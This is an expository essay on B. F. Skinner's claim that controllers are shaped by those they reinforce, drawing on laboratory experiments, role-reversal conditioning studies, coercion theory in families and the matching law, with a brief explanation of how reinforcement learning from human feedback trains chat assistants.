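# Reciprocal control: whether trainers, teachers and managers are shaped by those they reinforce

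## The claim that the controlled also control, and the terms it needs

Reciprocal control is the idea that rewards and punishments affect the person who gives them as well as the person who receives them. A teacher praises a pupil, the pupil works harder, and the harder work makes the teacher more likely to praise again. The idea comes from B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), a Harvard psychologist who studied how consequences change behaviour in laboratory animals and people. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), a polemic for general readers, he argued that a culture needs a technology of behaviour to survive. He thought objections to controlling people were mistaken because people's surroundings already control them, whether or not anyone planned it.

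This raises the question of who controls the controllers. The novelist Ayn Rand thought that Skinner was clearing the way for a dictatorship. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8* (2022), reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, gives his advice on preventing the misuse of power, which was to look past the controller's character to the conditions under which he controls. A page later, Skinner makes the general claim that "the relation between the controller and the controlled is reciprocal." He granted that an experimenter's apparatus plainly controls the pigeon inside it, but in another line the Foundation reprints, he added that "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon".

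Skinner went straight from the pigeon to people. RE:ONLINE's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, a teaching page about the book, quotes his list of seven pairs. He wrote that, in "a very real sense", the slave controls the slave driver, the child the parent, the employee the employer and the student the teacher. Patients likewise control their therapists, citizens their government and communicants their priest. RE:ONLINE also complains that Skinner offers no scientific evidence in the book and asks readers to trust his account of the science. The complaint is fair for the list of pairs, most of which get no more than four or five words. Settling whether students control teachers requires observing students and teachers, not pigeons. Observers need Skinner's vocabulary, which is small and fairly exact, to know what to look for.

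### The vocabulary of consequences

Operant behaviour depends on what has followed it in the past. People press a light switch because pressing it has lit the room before. A sneeze, by contrast, is a reflex triggered by dust in the nose.

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. In positive reinforcement the behaviour adds something, as when a diner gets a good meal at a restaurant and goes back. In negative reinforcement the behaviour ends or reduces something unpleasant. Skinner's example is a person who moves out of a hot sun into the shade and is then more likely to do so the next time the sun is hot. "Negative" refers to the removal, and the behaviour still becomes more frequent.

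Readers often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which is meant to make behaviour rarer. The punisher adds something unpleasant after the behaviour or takes away something pleasant, as a parking fine takes away money. Skinner doubted that punishment weakens behaviour permanently. Extinction also makes behaviour rarer, but it works by ending the reinforcement. Someone whose calls to a friend go unanswered eventually stops calling. Emotional outbursts can accompany the decline, and Skinner noted that an adult faced with a stuck drawer may pound the desk before giving up.

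A contingency is the rule that links a behaviour to its consequence, such as a vending machine's rule that inserting a coin produces a drink. A schedule specifies how regularly the consequence follows the behaviour. A working vending machine delivers a drink every time, whereas a lottery pays after an unpredictable number of tickets, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Schedules matter because behaviour that has been rewarded only occasionally lasts much longer once the rewards stop. Skinner reported that, on some intermittent schedules, a pigeon may peck as many as 10,000 times after the food stops before extinction is more or less complete. Shaping means building a new behaviour by reinforcing successive steps towards it. For example, a parent may at first fetch a drink for a toddler who says "wa", and some months later only for one who says "water".

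Skinner defined a reinforcer only by its effect. Praise, money or a smile is a reinforcer for a particular person only if it makes that person's preceding behaviour more frequent, and the only way to find out is to try it. He argued that this definition is not circular, because sorting events by their observed effects is ordinary classification. It would be circular only if someone then explained the effect by saying that the event is reinforcing. The best test is to supply the consequence, withhold it and supply it again, and to see whether the frequency of the behaviour changes accordingly. Asking people is a poor substitute, because a person can respond to a consequence for years without noticing the connection. A teacher's sincere report therefore cannot establish whether her pupils' reactions affect her methods.

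Engineers borrowed the word "reinforcement" for a family of machine learning methods. A program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more frequent. The reward plays the same role as food for a hungry pigeon, though the term doesn't imply that the program enjoys it. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. A chat assistant's answers come with no score, so developers ask people to rate or compare them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments to predict how highly a person would rate a new answer. They adjust the assistant until it produces more of the answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who rate the answers are in the position of the trainer, and the assistant is the party being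 trained.

### How Skinner analysed an exchange between two people

In 1953 Skinner had worked out a method for studying such pairs, whose exchanges he called social episodes. The analyst first treats B as part of A's surroundings, like the weather or a vending machine, and asks what B contributes to A's behaviour. The analyst then treats A as part of B's surroundings and asks the same question. Together, the two accounts reconstruct the episode, and they are complete when they include everything needed to explain what each person did. Skinner saw no need to add a special faculty of empathy or intuition.

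In Skinner's simple worked example, A asks B for a cigarette and gets one. B influences A before anyone speaks, just by being present. A has learned to ask for cigarettes only when someone is there, and has probably also learned to tell who is likely to give one. B either has given A cigarettes before or resembles someone who has. B's presence is therefore what Skinner calls a "discriminative stimulus", a cue that marks an occasion on which asking has worked in the past.

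A then influences B by speaking. The words "Give me a cigarette" are a cue for B, who waits for a sign that a cigarette will be welcome before offering one. The request is a good sign because the craving that makes A ask also makes A glad to accept. B hands over the cigarette, which reinforces A's asking and completes the explanation of A's side of the exchange.

Nothing obvious has yet reinforced B for giving A the cigarette. The sight of A smoking contentedly may be enough, but Skinner thought the habit of giving would be more stable with a more conspicuous consequence, which A supplies by saying "Thank you". Thanks are a conditioned reinforcer, which means that, like money, they reinforce because they have been associated with other reinforcers. B may answer "Not at all", which makes A more likely to say thank you another time. Within a few seconds, B's presence and A's request have served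 as cues, B has reinforced A with the cigarette and the polite reply, and A has reinforced B with thanks.

Skinner then changed one detail, so that A's words carry a threat that B can escape only by complying. The request becomes a demand, and relief from the threat now reinforces B's giving. The "Thank you" mainly signals that the danger has passed. The exchange of the cigarette and the courtesies might look the same to an onlooker.

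That variation matters for the slave and the driver, the most provocative pair in the 1971 list. As Skinner describes it, the driver whips the slave when he stops working, and the slave escapes the whip by starting again. His return to work reinforces the driver's use of the whip. The same pattern holds for the parent who nags until the child does the chore, the blackmailer whose victim pays, and the teacher who threatens failure until the class pays attention. All of these are reciprocal in Skinner's sense. But a person can reinforce another's methods without getting anything he wants. The slave's compliance makes further whipping more likely, so if this is control, it makes his own situation worse, and he would much rather not have it.

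Cooperation can be lopsided too. Skinner described a demonstration with two pigeons in adjacent cages, separated by a glass plate, each with a column of three buttons. Both birds got food only when they pecked matching buttons at the same moment, and only one of the three pairs worked at any time. One bird came to explore the buttons while the other pecked whichever button its neighbour was pecking. The follower's behaviour depended almost wholly on the leader, while the leader's depended on the apparatus, which varied the working pair at random. Yet the leader could not eat unless the follower followed, and from this Skinner concluded that a leader "is, in fact, led by his followers". The word "led" covers two different relations here. The leader's pecking shows the follower which button to peck, whereas the follower's pecking gives the leader no information about the buttons and only allows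 the leader's pecks to produce food.

### When the exchange does not settle

Skinner pointed out that in social life the source of reinforcement seldom stays independent of the behaviour it reinforces, and he thought this could make the behaviour unstable. His example is a child who pesters a parent for attention. At first the parent gives in after about three requests. As the pestering raises the parent's tolerance, it takes five requests and then seven, which trains the child to persist.

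Skinner gave a harsher example from eighteenth-century sailing ships. Sailors amused themselves by tying several boys in a ring to a mast by their left hands. Each boy held a stick or whip in his right hand, with orders to strike the boy in front whenever he felt a blow from the boy behind. The sailors began the game with one light stroke. It was in every boy's interest to keep the blows gentle, but the game always ended in "a furious lashing". Skinner's explanation was that each boy probably underestimated the force of his own blows, and that a boy who is struck repeatedly becomes angry and hits harder.

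A very small bias is enough to make the blows escalate, even if no boy intends it. If each boy in a ring of six strikes just 5 per cent harder than the blow he felt, the blows will be more than four times as hard as the first one after five circuits (1.05 to the power of 30 is about 4.3).

The story is weak evidence because it is an anecdote told without a source, and the sailors' orders, rather than any reward, set the sticks moving. It does show how a small error grows when each party's output is the next party's input. The example of the pestering child is closer to Skinner's point because the contingency itself drifts. Skinner conjectured that such drift may be why the contingencies of society produce undesirable behaviour more often than comparable ones in inanimate nature.

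### Three things the claim could mean

The claim that the controlled also control the controller may mean only that there is causal influence, with the trained party's behavior changing the trainer's. Even this is not true by definition. In Skinner's example, a man may look into a shop window because a stranger is looking into it, and the stranger may walk on without having noticed him. Skinner held that the controller is usually affected in return, so whether this happens can be checked in each case.

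The claim may also mean that the trained party's responses reinforce the trainer's methods, making them more frequent by following them as consequences. This is much more specific than influence, because people respond to cues as well as to consequences. When a teacher sees puzzled faces and slows down, her pupils have influenced her, but their faces may have worked only as a signal, as B's presence did for A. To show reinforcement, an observer would have to find that she slows down more often as the term goes on because the faces clear when she does, and that she stops doing so if they stay puzzled. She might also have changed her pace because a colleague advised it.

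Or the claim may be that the parties have comparable power, meaning that each can do roughly as much to the other. Many people take "reciprocal" in this sense, and critics often attack it. Power is unequal, for example, when an employer can dismiss an employee and quickly hire another, or when a slave cannot dismiss the driver.

Skinner claimed that the controlled causally influence and reinforce their controllers, but not that they have comparable power. He wrote that a teacher's classroom practices are "shaped and maintained by the effects on his students", which is a statement about reinforcement and implies influence. In 1953 he called personal control an asymmetrical relation, in the same paragraph in which he described a baby whose crying controls its mother. He went further in his later book *About Behaviorism*. In one of its chapters, transcribed online as *The Question of Control*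 (2012), he named five groups whose mistreatment had become notorious: the very young, the aged, prisoners, people with psychoses and people with intellectual disabilities. He wrote that those in charge of all five groups face no strong countercontrol, his word for escape, resistance or attack by the controlled. Spencer, King and colleagues (2022) set out to revive the term in *Countercontrol*.

Small children appear on both of Skinner's lists, among those who control their parents and among those too weak to protest against the people who look after them. These claims are consistent if the first is about reinforcement and the second is about power. A baby who stops crying when its mother picks it up can reinforce her for doing so, but it can do nothing if she does not come.

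Skinner and his critics therefore tend not to answer each other's arguments. An employer's power to dismiss people is not evidence against the claim that employees' responses reinforce the way he manages them. Proof of that reinforcement would not reassure anyone who shares Rand's fear of a dictator, because obedient subjects reinforce a dictator's methods too.

The reinforcement claim needs the most work, and Skinner applied it to himself. In a sentence reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 9* (2022), he wrote that his kind of research modifies "the experimenter himself" more extensively than any other organism.

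## Experimenters conditioned by their subjects

Skinner made that remark near the end of a talk to the Eastern Psychological Association in April 1955. The American Psychological Association had asked him to describe how he worked, so he went through a trunkful of old notes and found that his career looked nothing like the textbook account of scientific method. In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, he said he had never started from a hypothesis, deduced a theorem and tested it. He offered his own history instead, asking the audience to imagine that they were clinicians and he was their patient. He concluded that his rats had conditioned him, saying that "the subjects we study reinforce us much more effectively than we reinforce them."

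Skinner thought a cartoon in the *Columbia Jester*, a student humour magazine, made the point well. In it, a rat boasts that it has conditioned the experimenter, because he drops in a piece of food every time it presses the bar. The joke doesn't quite fit Skinner's definition of reinforcement, because the press comes before the man drops the food and so acts as a cue, like a request for a cigarette. In Skinner's own laboratory, a mechanical dispenser soon took over the feeding. By his account, the record that the rats' movements left on a strip of paper changed his behaviour.

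### From a staircase to a lever

Skinner came to Harvard as a graduate student hoping to find in the behaviour of a whole animal the kind of order that Ivan Pavlov had found in dogs' salivation, so orderly results were rewarding to him. In his first apparatus, a rat crept out of a dark tunnel and down a flight of steps while he watched through a one-way window. A soft click sent it back into the tunnel, though repeated clicks had less and less effect. Skinner joked that the major result was that some of the rats had babies. He began to watch the young ones, dismantled the staircase and built a light platform on piano wires to measure how a baby rat tugs and then leaps when someone gently pulls its tail. The platform produced a good tracing of both movements. In his own terms, the tracing reinforced his behaviour of dropping a planned study for something more interesting.

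Skinner wondered whether the technique would work with adult rats, so he threw the platform away and built an eight-foot runway on glass plates that gave slightly as an animal ran or stopped. He fed each rat at the far end and carried it back to the start. He got tired of doing this, so he added a second alley that let the rat walk back by itself. He was learning to alter his equipment to save work, and the reinforcement was negative because the alteration ended a chore.

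The paper's clearest example of an experimenter conditioned by his subjects began with rats that lingered after eating. Skinner found the delays annoying, so he timed them with a stopwatch and plotted them. They seemed to change in an orderly way, and he forgot about the vibrations of the floor and began running rats only to time the delays.

Skinner's next runway tilted under the rat's weight and turned a wooden disc, which dropped food into a dish, so he only had to load the food, put in a rat and relax. He had made the disc from discarded apparatus and left its central spindle on. One day he wound a string round the spindle and let it unwind as the food ran out, which gave him a curve instead of a row of marks. On a cumulative record like this, each response moves the pen one step, and the slope shows how fast the animal is responding. The curve showed changes of rate that Skinner thought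 he would otherwise have missed. Seeing these changes reinforced his use of cumulative records, which he was still recommending to colleagues in 1955.

Skinner eventually saw that he did not need the runway. The rat could reach into a covered tray, and later it could press a lever, which he chose because it was the first device at hand. Then the food dispenser jammed, and the rat's pressing died away in a smooth curve caused only by the lack of food. Skinner at first treated the jam as a defect and hurried to repair it. But the first complete extinction curve excited him, as he later recalled, and it reinforced his withholding of food. He was soon disconnecting the dispenser on purpose.

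Skinner's work on schedules began with a shortage of pellets. He made them about a dozen at a time on a copy of a druggist's pill machine. His eight rats each ate a hundred a day, so a day's supply took nearly seventy rounds of rolling and cutting. One Saturday afternoon he worked out that he would run out by half past ten on Monday morning unless he spent the rest of the day at the machine. He decided instead to reward at most one press a minute. The pellets then lasted almost indefinitely, and each rat settled to a fairly constant rate of pressing. An easier weekend and a steady record both rewarded him for rationing the food, and he began to study the effects of occasional rewards.

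The paper also describes experiments with large groups of animals, which W. T. Heron drew Skinner into at the University of Minnesota. They acquired twenty-four boxes with a recorder that averaged the animals' curves, and published one study of ninety-five rats. But changing an experiment now meant altering twenty-four machines, and they could not move on to discover anything new. Skinner later had to train animals for practical tasks, where an average is no help. He joked that a circus audience does not come to see a statistically significant difference between trained and untrained dogs. After this work, he returned to experiments with single animals.

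Skinner's case history has the weaknesses of a memoir as evidence. He chose the episodes, and he knew what moral he wanted to draw from them. Several of the changes happened only once, so they can't show a behaviour becoming more frequent, and nobody removed the orderly curves and then restored them to see whether his habits changed. The curves might also have influenced him as information rather than as reinforcement, since an orderly plot of delays is good evidence that delays are worth studying. Skinner would probably have replied that such reasoning is itself behaviour shaped by past consequences, but his case history can't separate the two explanations. He admitted that it is a mistake "to argue too much from one case history". He also measured nothing that would support his claim that research of this sort controls the experimenter more completely than it controls the rat.

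### The interviewer who was really the subject

A proper test needs someone who believes he is the trainer and a trainee whose progress the real experimenters can start and stop. Rosenfeld and Baer reported two such tests. The first, published in 1969, was an interview in which one of the two people was a double agent. They reported the second in *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning* (1970).

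The interviewee was the experimenter, although the interviewer thought he had that role himself. The interviewer had been told to reinforce a particular movement whenever the interviewee made it. The interviewee used that movement to reinforce one of the verbal prompts with which the interviewer kept the session going. Suppose, for example, that the interviewer sometimes said "Go on" and sometimes "What else?" If the interviewee makes the movement only after "Go on", the interviewer's training seems to succeed just after he has said "Go on". If that success reinforces him, he will say it more often.

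Once that had happened, the interviewee could start rewarding the other prompt. He produced seven reversals this way in the relative rates of two of the interviewer's prompts. This is close to the on-and-off test that Skinner recommended. Fatigue or boredom might explain one change in the interviewer's phrasing, but neither would explain repeated reversals that followed the interviewee's plan. If the rates had been equally likely to move either way at each switch, the chance of all seven moving in the intended direction would have been 1 in 128 (2^7). That figure overstates the evidence if the interviewee waited for each reversal to appear before he switched again.

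Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the interviewer frequently, and his answers showed no awareness that his prompts were changing. He could tell that his success with the interviewee varied, but his theories about why were irrelevant to the real cause. A mistaken theory could have led him to the correct phrase if it had been related to that cause. For example, he might have believed that a warm tone worked and happened to use that tone with one prompt and not the other.

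The procedure didn't work equally well on everyone. Rosenfeld and Baer suggested that features of the setting, and the other ways people habitually used the chosen phrases, might eventually explain the differences. This conjecture is plausible, because someone who already says "Go on" in every conversation has less room to say it more often.

The exchange was also less mutual than it looked. The interviewee made the movement according to his plan, not because the interviewer's rewards had made it more frequent. Unlike Skinner's rats, which did learn to press the lever, the double agent only pretended to learn. The experiment therefore isolates one half of reciprocal control, the trainee's effect on the trainer.

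Another doubt is that a human double agent knows which prompt he is trying to encourage and might smile or lean forward at the right moment without meaning to. The experimenters could then credit the movement with an effect that his manner produced. For the 1970 version, Rosenfeld and Baer replaced him with a tape recorder, which could not give such unintended cues. The participants again believed that they were experimenters. Each spoke over an intercom to what sounded like a person, asked for nouns one at a time and awarded points for fluent pronunciation. One track of the tape held fluently spoken nouns and the other held disfluent ones, so the way a participant asked could determine which kind was played.

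The conditioning worked, and neither of the two participants noticed it. Two people are enough to establish that the effect can occur without unintended hints from a partner, but not to estimate what share of people would show it. The use of a tape also shows that the trainee doesn't have to intend to control the trainer. The first interviewee was trying to control somebody, but the tape recorder had no intentions, and Skinner's rats weren't trying to control anyone. A trainer's habits can change simply because success follows some of them and not others, although here Rosenfeld and Baer had arranged which ones it would follow.

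### Whether people can be conditioned without noticing

Rosenfeld and Baer cared about what their participants noticed because psychologists had been arguing for nearly twenty years about the role of awareness in conditioning. If people change their behaviour only after working out which behaviour is reinforced, "conditioning" may just mean following a rule they have discovered and could decide not to follow.

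The argument began with an experiment that Joel Greenspoon described in 1950. He asked people to say words in no particular order and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. Plural nouns became more frequent, yet he reported that the speakers could report neither the murmur nor the change in their own speech. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes two similar later experiments in which most participants could identify the reinforcers, and several could identify the rewarded class of words. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* recounts that when a class of students tried to reproduce Greenspoon's effect, a few succeeded and most failed. Verplanck, however, reported in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* that people could use reinforcement to change how often others stated opinions in ordinary conversation.

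Critics of the early experiments suspected that a few vague questions at the end had failed to detect what the participants knew. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* replaced the interview with a more objective measure and found that only aware participants improved. Giving people more trials did not affect their performance. Brewer (1972) wrote *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to the whole psychology department at the University of Illinois, to accompany a review in which he argued that there was no evidence for unconscious, automatic conditioning in adult humans. He wanted the department to move its teaching and research towards the higher mental processes. Many years later, he said the letter had made his tenure decision very close.

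Rosenfeld and Baer thought that results of the kind Brewer relied on might be self-fulfilling. A subject who hears "mmm-hmm" after certain words in a psychology laboratory knows there is something to work out, so he looks for the rule and follows it if he finds it. Awareness and improvement will then go together, whether or not someone who wasn't looking for a rule could improve without awareness. Role reversal was meant to stop the subject looking by giving him a different puzzle, the behaviour of the person he is supposed to be training, and so less reason to examine his own.

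Verplanck objected that both sides were asking a badly posed question, because whatever people say about a rule is itself behaviour that consequences can change. His *Unaware of where's awareness* describes an experiment in which college students sorted picture cards into two piles. Cards with one main object belonged on the right, and cards with two or more on the left. Students in two of the groups had to state the rule they were following before they placed each card. In one of these groups, the experimenter said "Right" when the card went to the correct pile. In the other, he said it when the student stated the correct rule, wherever the card went. Once a student had got ten in a row right, the experimenter began calling four in every ten correct responses "Wrong".

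The students' words and actions then diverged. Those rewarded for stating the rule gave some version of it on 94.2 per cent of trials but placed only 76.8 per cent of the cards correctly. Those rewarded for placing cards got 71.8 per cent right but gave a version of the rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials. Verplanck took both gaps as evidence that a stated rule need not govern the behaviour it describes.

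Guesswork is enough to explain the second gap. With two piles, a student who follows a useless rule still places about half the cards correctly. Adding half of the remaining 51.6 per cent to 48.4 gives 74.2, slightly more than the students achieved. Guesswork can't explain why some students announced the right rule and then put the card in the wrong pile, but they had nothing to gain by placing it correctly. Their lapses are still a reason for caution about the double agent, because Rosenfeld and Baer's evidence about awareness consists of what the interviewer told them.

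The closest later study also used a decoy. Lieberman et al. (1998), in *Reinforcement without awareness*, acknowledged that most studies with adequate checks had failed to show learning without awareness. They told participants that the experiment was about extrasensory perception and asked them to say which of two words the experimenter was thinking of, but whether an answer counted as a success depended on how loudly the participant spoke. In both experiments, participants spoke at the rewarded loudness more often as the trials went on, although they reported no connection between their behaviour and the outcomes. Like the interviewer, they were concentrating on a different problem, and the rewarded feature of their speech was incidental to it.

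Many of the recent failures concern people who cannot see the cue at all. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known claim that people can learn to choose rewarding symbols they don't consciously see. That attempt, *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023), found evidence that no such learning took place. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) recorded heartbeats during a similar task. People's hearts normally slow more after a mistake than after a success. This difference appeared only when participants had seen the symbol, which suggests that they weren't registering their errors when they hadn't seen it. The interviewer in 1969, however,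 could hear his own prompts and see the movements that followed, but missed the connection between them.

*Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* reports no sign of fear conditioning, in behaviour or brain recordings, among people who hadn't realised which cue predicted the unpleasant event. The researchers declined to extend that finding to learning from rewards, which the double agent used. Unnoticed conditioning by reward therefore remains possible. The decoy experiments are the best evidence for it, but psychologists have found it hard to produce reliably.

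Skinner's claim about trainers doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. A teacher who notices that her class goes quiet whenever she threatens a test may threaten tests more often. Her pupils' silence has then reinforced her threats, even though she could explain what happened. Brewer would attribute the change to her expectations and Skinner to the consequences of her threats, but on either account her pupils' response has changed her methods. If she hadn't noticed the pattern, she would find their influence harder to resist.

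Rosenfeld and Baer showed that a person can be conditioned through his own attempt to condition someone else. They could not tell how often this happens, because they themselves had set up the link between the trainer's words and the trainee's success. Outside the laboratory that link may be weak. A class may improve weeks after its teacher changes her methods, or for unrelated reasons, and she may then repeat a useless method because it happened to come before an improvement. Babies give much quicker feedback, since a crying infant may stop within seconds of being picked up.

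## Children who change how adults raise and teach them

A baby who stops crying when picked up can reward its mother for picking it up, and both are better off. This mutual reinforcement can go wrong with an older child. A four-year-old asks for sweets at a supermarket checkout, and his father says no. The boy screams, people in the queue turn round, and the father hands him the sweets, which stops the screaming. The sweets have positively reinforced the screaming, and the end of the screaming has negatively reinforced the father's giving in. At the next checkout, the boy is likely to scream sooner and his father is likely to give in sooner.

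The American psychologist Gerald Patterson built coercion theory on exchanges of this kind. Coercion here means using something unpleasant to make another person comply, and both parents and children can do this. *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States* traces the theory to research in the mid-1960s on why some children stay aggressive. Many studies of family conflict had been sociological, but Patterson's group in Oregon watched parents and children together and analysed what each did.

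*Adult Maltese Women's Understanding of How Childhood Domestic Violence Has Impacted Their Relationships with Their Parents and Siblings* describes a version without sweets, in which a parent tells a child off for misbehaving, the child behaves worse, and the parent drops the matter. The child has escaped the telling-off and the parent has escaped the bad behaviour, so each has negatively reinforced the other. If the father at the checkout instead shouts and the boy goes quiet, the quiet reinforces the shouting. Coercion theory can therefore account for both parents who give in and parents who turn harsh, and the same parent may do both.

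Giving in to a child's screaming only some of the time is a particularly bad policy, because occasional rewards make the screaming more persistent. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that in a Chinese sample, both harsh and overly indulgent parenting predicted children's later aggression. That fits coercion theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that children need moderate, predictable rules.

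This can happen without anyone planning it. If the father gives in, he gets quiet within seconds but more screaming over the following weeks. If he refuses, the scene gets worse now and the next month may be better, but that improvement comes too late to do much to reinforce his refusal at the checkout.

### How much screaming a payoff buys

So far the theory predicts only that both behaviours will grow. To predict how often a boy will scream rather than ask nicely, Patterson's followers needed a rule about choice, and they borrowed one from pigeons. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys to peck. Each key had its own schedule, on which food became available after unpredictable intervals, and pecking one key had no effect on the schedule of the other. Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *The Matching Law: A Tutorial for Practitioners*, describe what he found. The birds divided their pecks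 between the keys in almost exactly the proportions in which the keys paid out. Written as an equation, this is the matching law:

B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are the rates of two behaviours, and R1 and R2 are the rates at which each is reinforced. If a bird's pecks are reinforced 40 times an hour on the left key and 20 times an hour on the right, it should make two-thirds of its pecks on the left.

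Suppose B1 is screaming and B2 is asking politely, and that screaming gets a boy what he wants six times a week while asking gets it twice. The law predicts that three-quarters of his attempts will be screams (6/8). If his parents start to grant six polite requests a week, the prediction falls to a half, even though screaming still gets him what he wants six times a week. The prediction depends on how often screaming works relative to asking, so a child may scream a lot because screaming works well or because nothing else works.

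Reed and Kaplan describe an experiment that tested this directly. Borrero and colleagues varied how often they rewarded problem behaviour and appropriate behaviour in children with developmental disabilities. The children shifted between the two behaviours as the law predicts. Because the experimenters set the reward rates, the children's characters cannot explain the shifts.

Matching is seldom perfect, so researchers usually fit a more flexible version, which William Baum proposed in 1974:

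log(B1/B2) = s × log(R1/R2) + b

The number s measures how sensitive behaviour is to reinforcement. When s is 1 and b is 0, the equation reduces to the original law. Reed and Kaplan give the example of an invented client whose s is 0.87. If his aggression were reinforced three times as often as his asking, he would be aggressive about 2.6 times as often as he asked, rather than three times. The number b measures bias, a preference that the rate of reward doesn't explain. Pupils who could earn either nickels or classroom money for doing maths problems did more of the nickel problems than the reward rates predicted. In another experiment, pupils shifted towards the easier problems even when the harder ones were better rewarded.

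The law applies to adults too. Reed and Kaplan suggest that a teacher may favour one classroom example over another because it interested her students more in the past, or because it was easier to explain. Effort probably biases parents as well. Handing over sweets takes much less effort than sitting through ten minutes of screaming, so a parent may give in more often than the reinforcement alone would predict.

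Snyder and Patterson (1995), in *Individual differences in social aggression*, applied the matching law to conflicts between mothers and sons. They observed ten aggressive and ten nonaggressive boys, aged four or five, with their mothers for ten hours each. For each tactic a boy used in a conflict, they calculated how likely his mother was to end the conflict in response, relative to his other tactics. Boys tended to choose the tactics that had worked best in an earlier period. Mothers' choices likewise tracked how readily their sons had backed down in response to each tactic. Aggressive tactics were not equally effective in the two groups of families, and this difference helped to predict which mothers and sons would be aggressive later.

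The result for the mothers is about as close as anyone has come to observing Skinner's claim in the home. The boys' reactions were consequences of what their mothers did, and the mothers did more of whatever had produced the right reaction. Rewards and behaviour were also measured in different periods, so the same quarrel could not count towards both. But the study was small, and a correlation is weaker evidence than a fit to Herrnstein's equation. Any child who does more of what works will produce a positive correlation, even if his behaviour doesn't match his rewards in the exact proportions Herrnstein found. Snyder and Patterson also didn't change anyone's rewards, so a boy's temper might explain both why his mother backed down early on and why he was still screaming later.

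### Which way the influence runs

In 1968, the psychologist Richard Bell pointed out that if parents who punish harshly tend to have aggressive children, the children's aggression could explain the punishment equally well. Researchers had usually concluded that the punishment made the children aggressive. Bell thought that children differ from birth in ways that affect how parents treat them, and he wanted researchers to stop assuming that influence ran only from parent to child. His argument showed that observing families only once could not support the usual conclusion, though that conclusion might still be right.

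Following families over time helps a little to show who influences whom, because later events cannot cause earlier ones. *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* summarises several such studies. Some found that poor discipline went with more aggression in children. Others found that children's behaviour predicted later parenting. Aggressive behaviour predicted more psychological control, which means control through guilt or the withdrawal of affection. Among adolescent girls, problem behaviour predicted a later fall in the parental support and control they perceived, but the parenting they perceived did not predict their later behaviour.

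Parents who give up on a difficult daughter would produce this pattern for the girls, and according to coercion theory, some parents do give up. But the study relied on the girls' own reports of how their parents behaved. A girl who is in trouble at school may think her parents have become less supportive when they haven't changed.

The larger objection is that something else may be responsible for the behaviour of both parent and child. A hot-tempered father may have a hot-tempered son because the son inherited his temper. Both would shout a good deal even if neither had ever reinforced the other. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* makes the point that parents with a history of antisocial behaviour pass on both their genes and the home they create. Stress can have a similar effect. *Changes in coercive parenting and child externalizing behavior across COVID-19* considers parents and children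 during the pandemic, when the same confinement could have made both of them worse. ("Externalizing" behaviour is aggression, defiance and other trouble directed outwards.)

According to *Annual Research Review*, babies with irritable temperaments who are hard to soothe can wear out their parents, who may then become less warm, harsher and less consistent. This is one way children influence parents, but it is an alternative to the reinforcement explanation. An exhausted mother may snap at her baby because she has slept for only three hours, rather than because snapping has worked before.

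Anderson, Lytton and Romney addressed much of the objection in 1986 by observing mothers with other women's sons as well as their own. They recruited mothers of boys with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, and mothers of boys without it. Each mother spent time with her own son and with other women's sons from both groups. Both groups of mothers made more demands of the boys with conduct disorder, and reacted to them more negatively, than they did with the other boys. Since a mother is not related to another woman's son and has not lived through the same family troubles, such as divorce or debt, the difference in how she treats these boys must come largely from the boys themselves.

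The exchange doesn't show how the boys came to behave as they did. A boy might have learned to defy adults at home because his mother backed down, then brought the habit to his session with another boy's mother. The sessions were also short, so although they show that a defiant boy gets harsher treatment from an adult he has just met, his defiance may have served only as a cue.

Adoption studies offer another way to separate genes from upbringing, because adoptive parents raise a child who did not inherit their temper. O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1998 that children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour received more negative parenting from their adoptive parents than other adopted children did. The adoptive parents were presumably responding to something the children had inherited. In these families, a genetic explanation therefore describes how the child's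 influence on the parents starts and doesn't rule that influence out. These studies don't show what then keeps the negative parenting going.

### Pupils with a script

Classrooms are easier to experiment on than families because a researcher can tell pupils how to behave. In 1971 Klein ran an experiment with 24 guest teachers, whose students followed a script that had them alternate between positive, negative and natural behaviour. The teachers behaved more positively when the students were positive and less so when they were negative. Each teacher's genes, temperament and troubles at home stayed the same throughout the lesson, so they can't explain the changes.

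Guest teachers are an odd group to generalise from, though. They had no history with the class or routine to fall back on, and they may have watched the students' faces more anxiously than a regular teacher would. They also saw the students' reactions at once, unlike written end-of-course ratings. Klein had shown influence in the broad sense, but as with the exchanged sons, a quick response to a frown may be a response to a signal.

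Sherman and Cormier (1974) tried a longer intervention with one teacher and two pupils. They rewarded the pupils for behaving appropriately but did not intervene with the teacher. Carstens (1975) reports in *Youths as behavior change agents in an institution* that as the pupils' behaviour improved, a larger share of the teacher's remarks to them were positive and a smaller share were negative.

The result comes from only one teacher, and it could have occurred without any change in her rule for when to praise or scold. Suppose a teacher praises a pupil every time he finishes a page and scolds him every time he throws something. If he finishes more pages and throws fewer things, she will praise him more and scold him less while following the same rule. To change that rule, her pupils would have to reward her for praising them.

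Graubard, Rosenberg and Miller (1971) trained children whom their school regarded as "deviant", with the aim of getting them more praise and less punishment from their teacher. According to Carstens, the children first recorded the remarks they and the teacher exchanged and sorted them into positive and negative. They then learned to make eye contact and respond warmly when the teacher did something positive, and to look away and ignore anything negative. In Skinner's terms, they were reinforcing the teacher's positive remarks and extinguishing the negative ones. Rosenfeld and Baer's double agent had used the same method with "Go on", but these children wanted the result for themselves.

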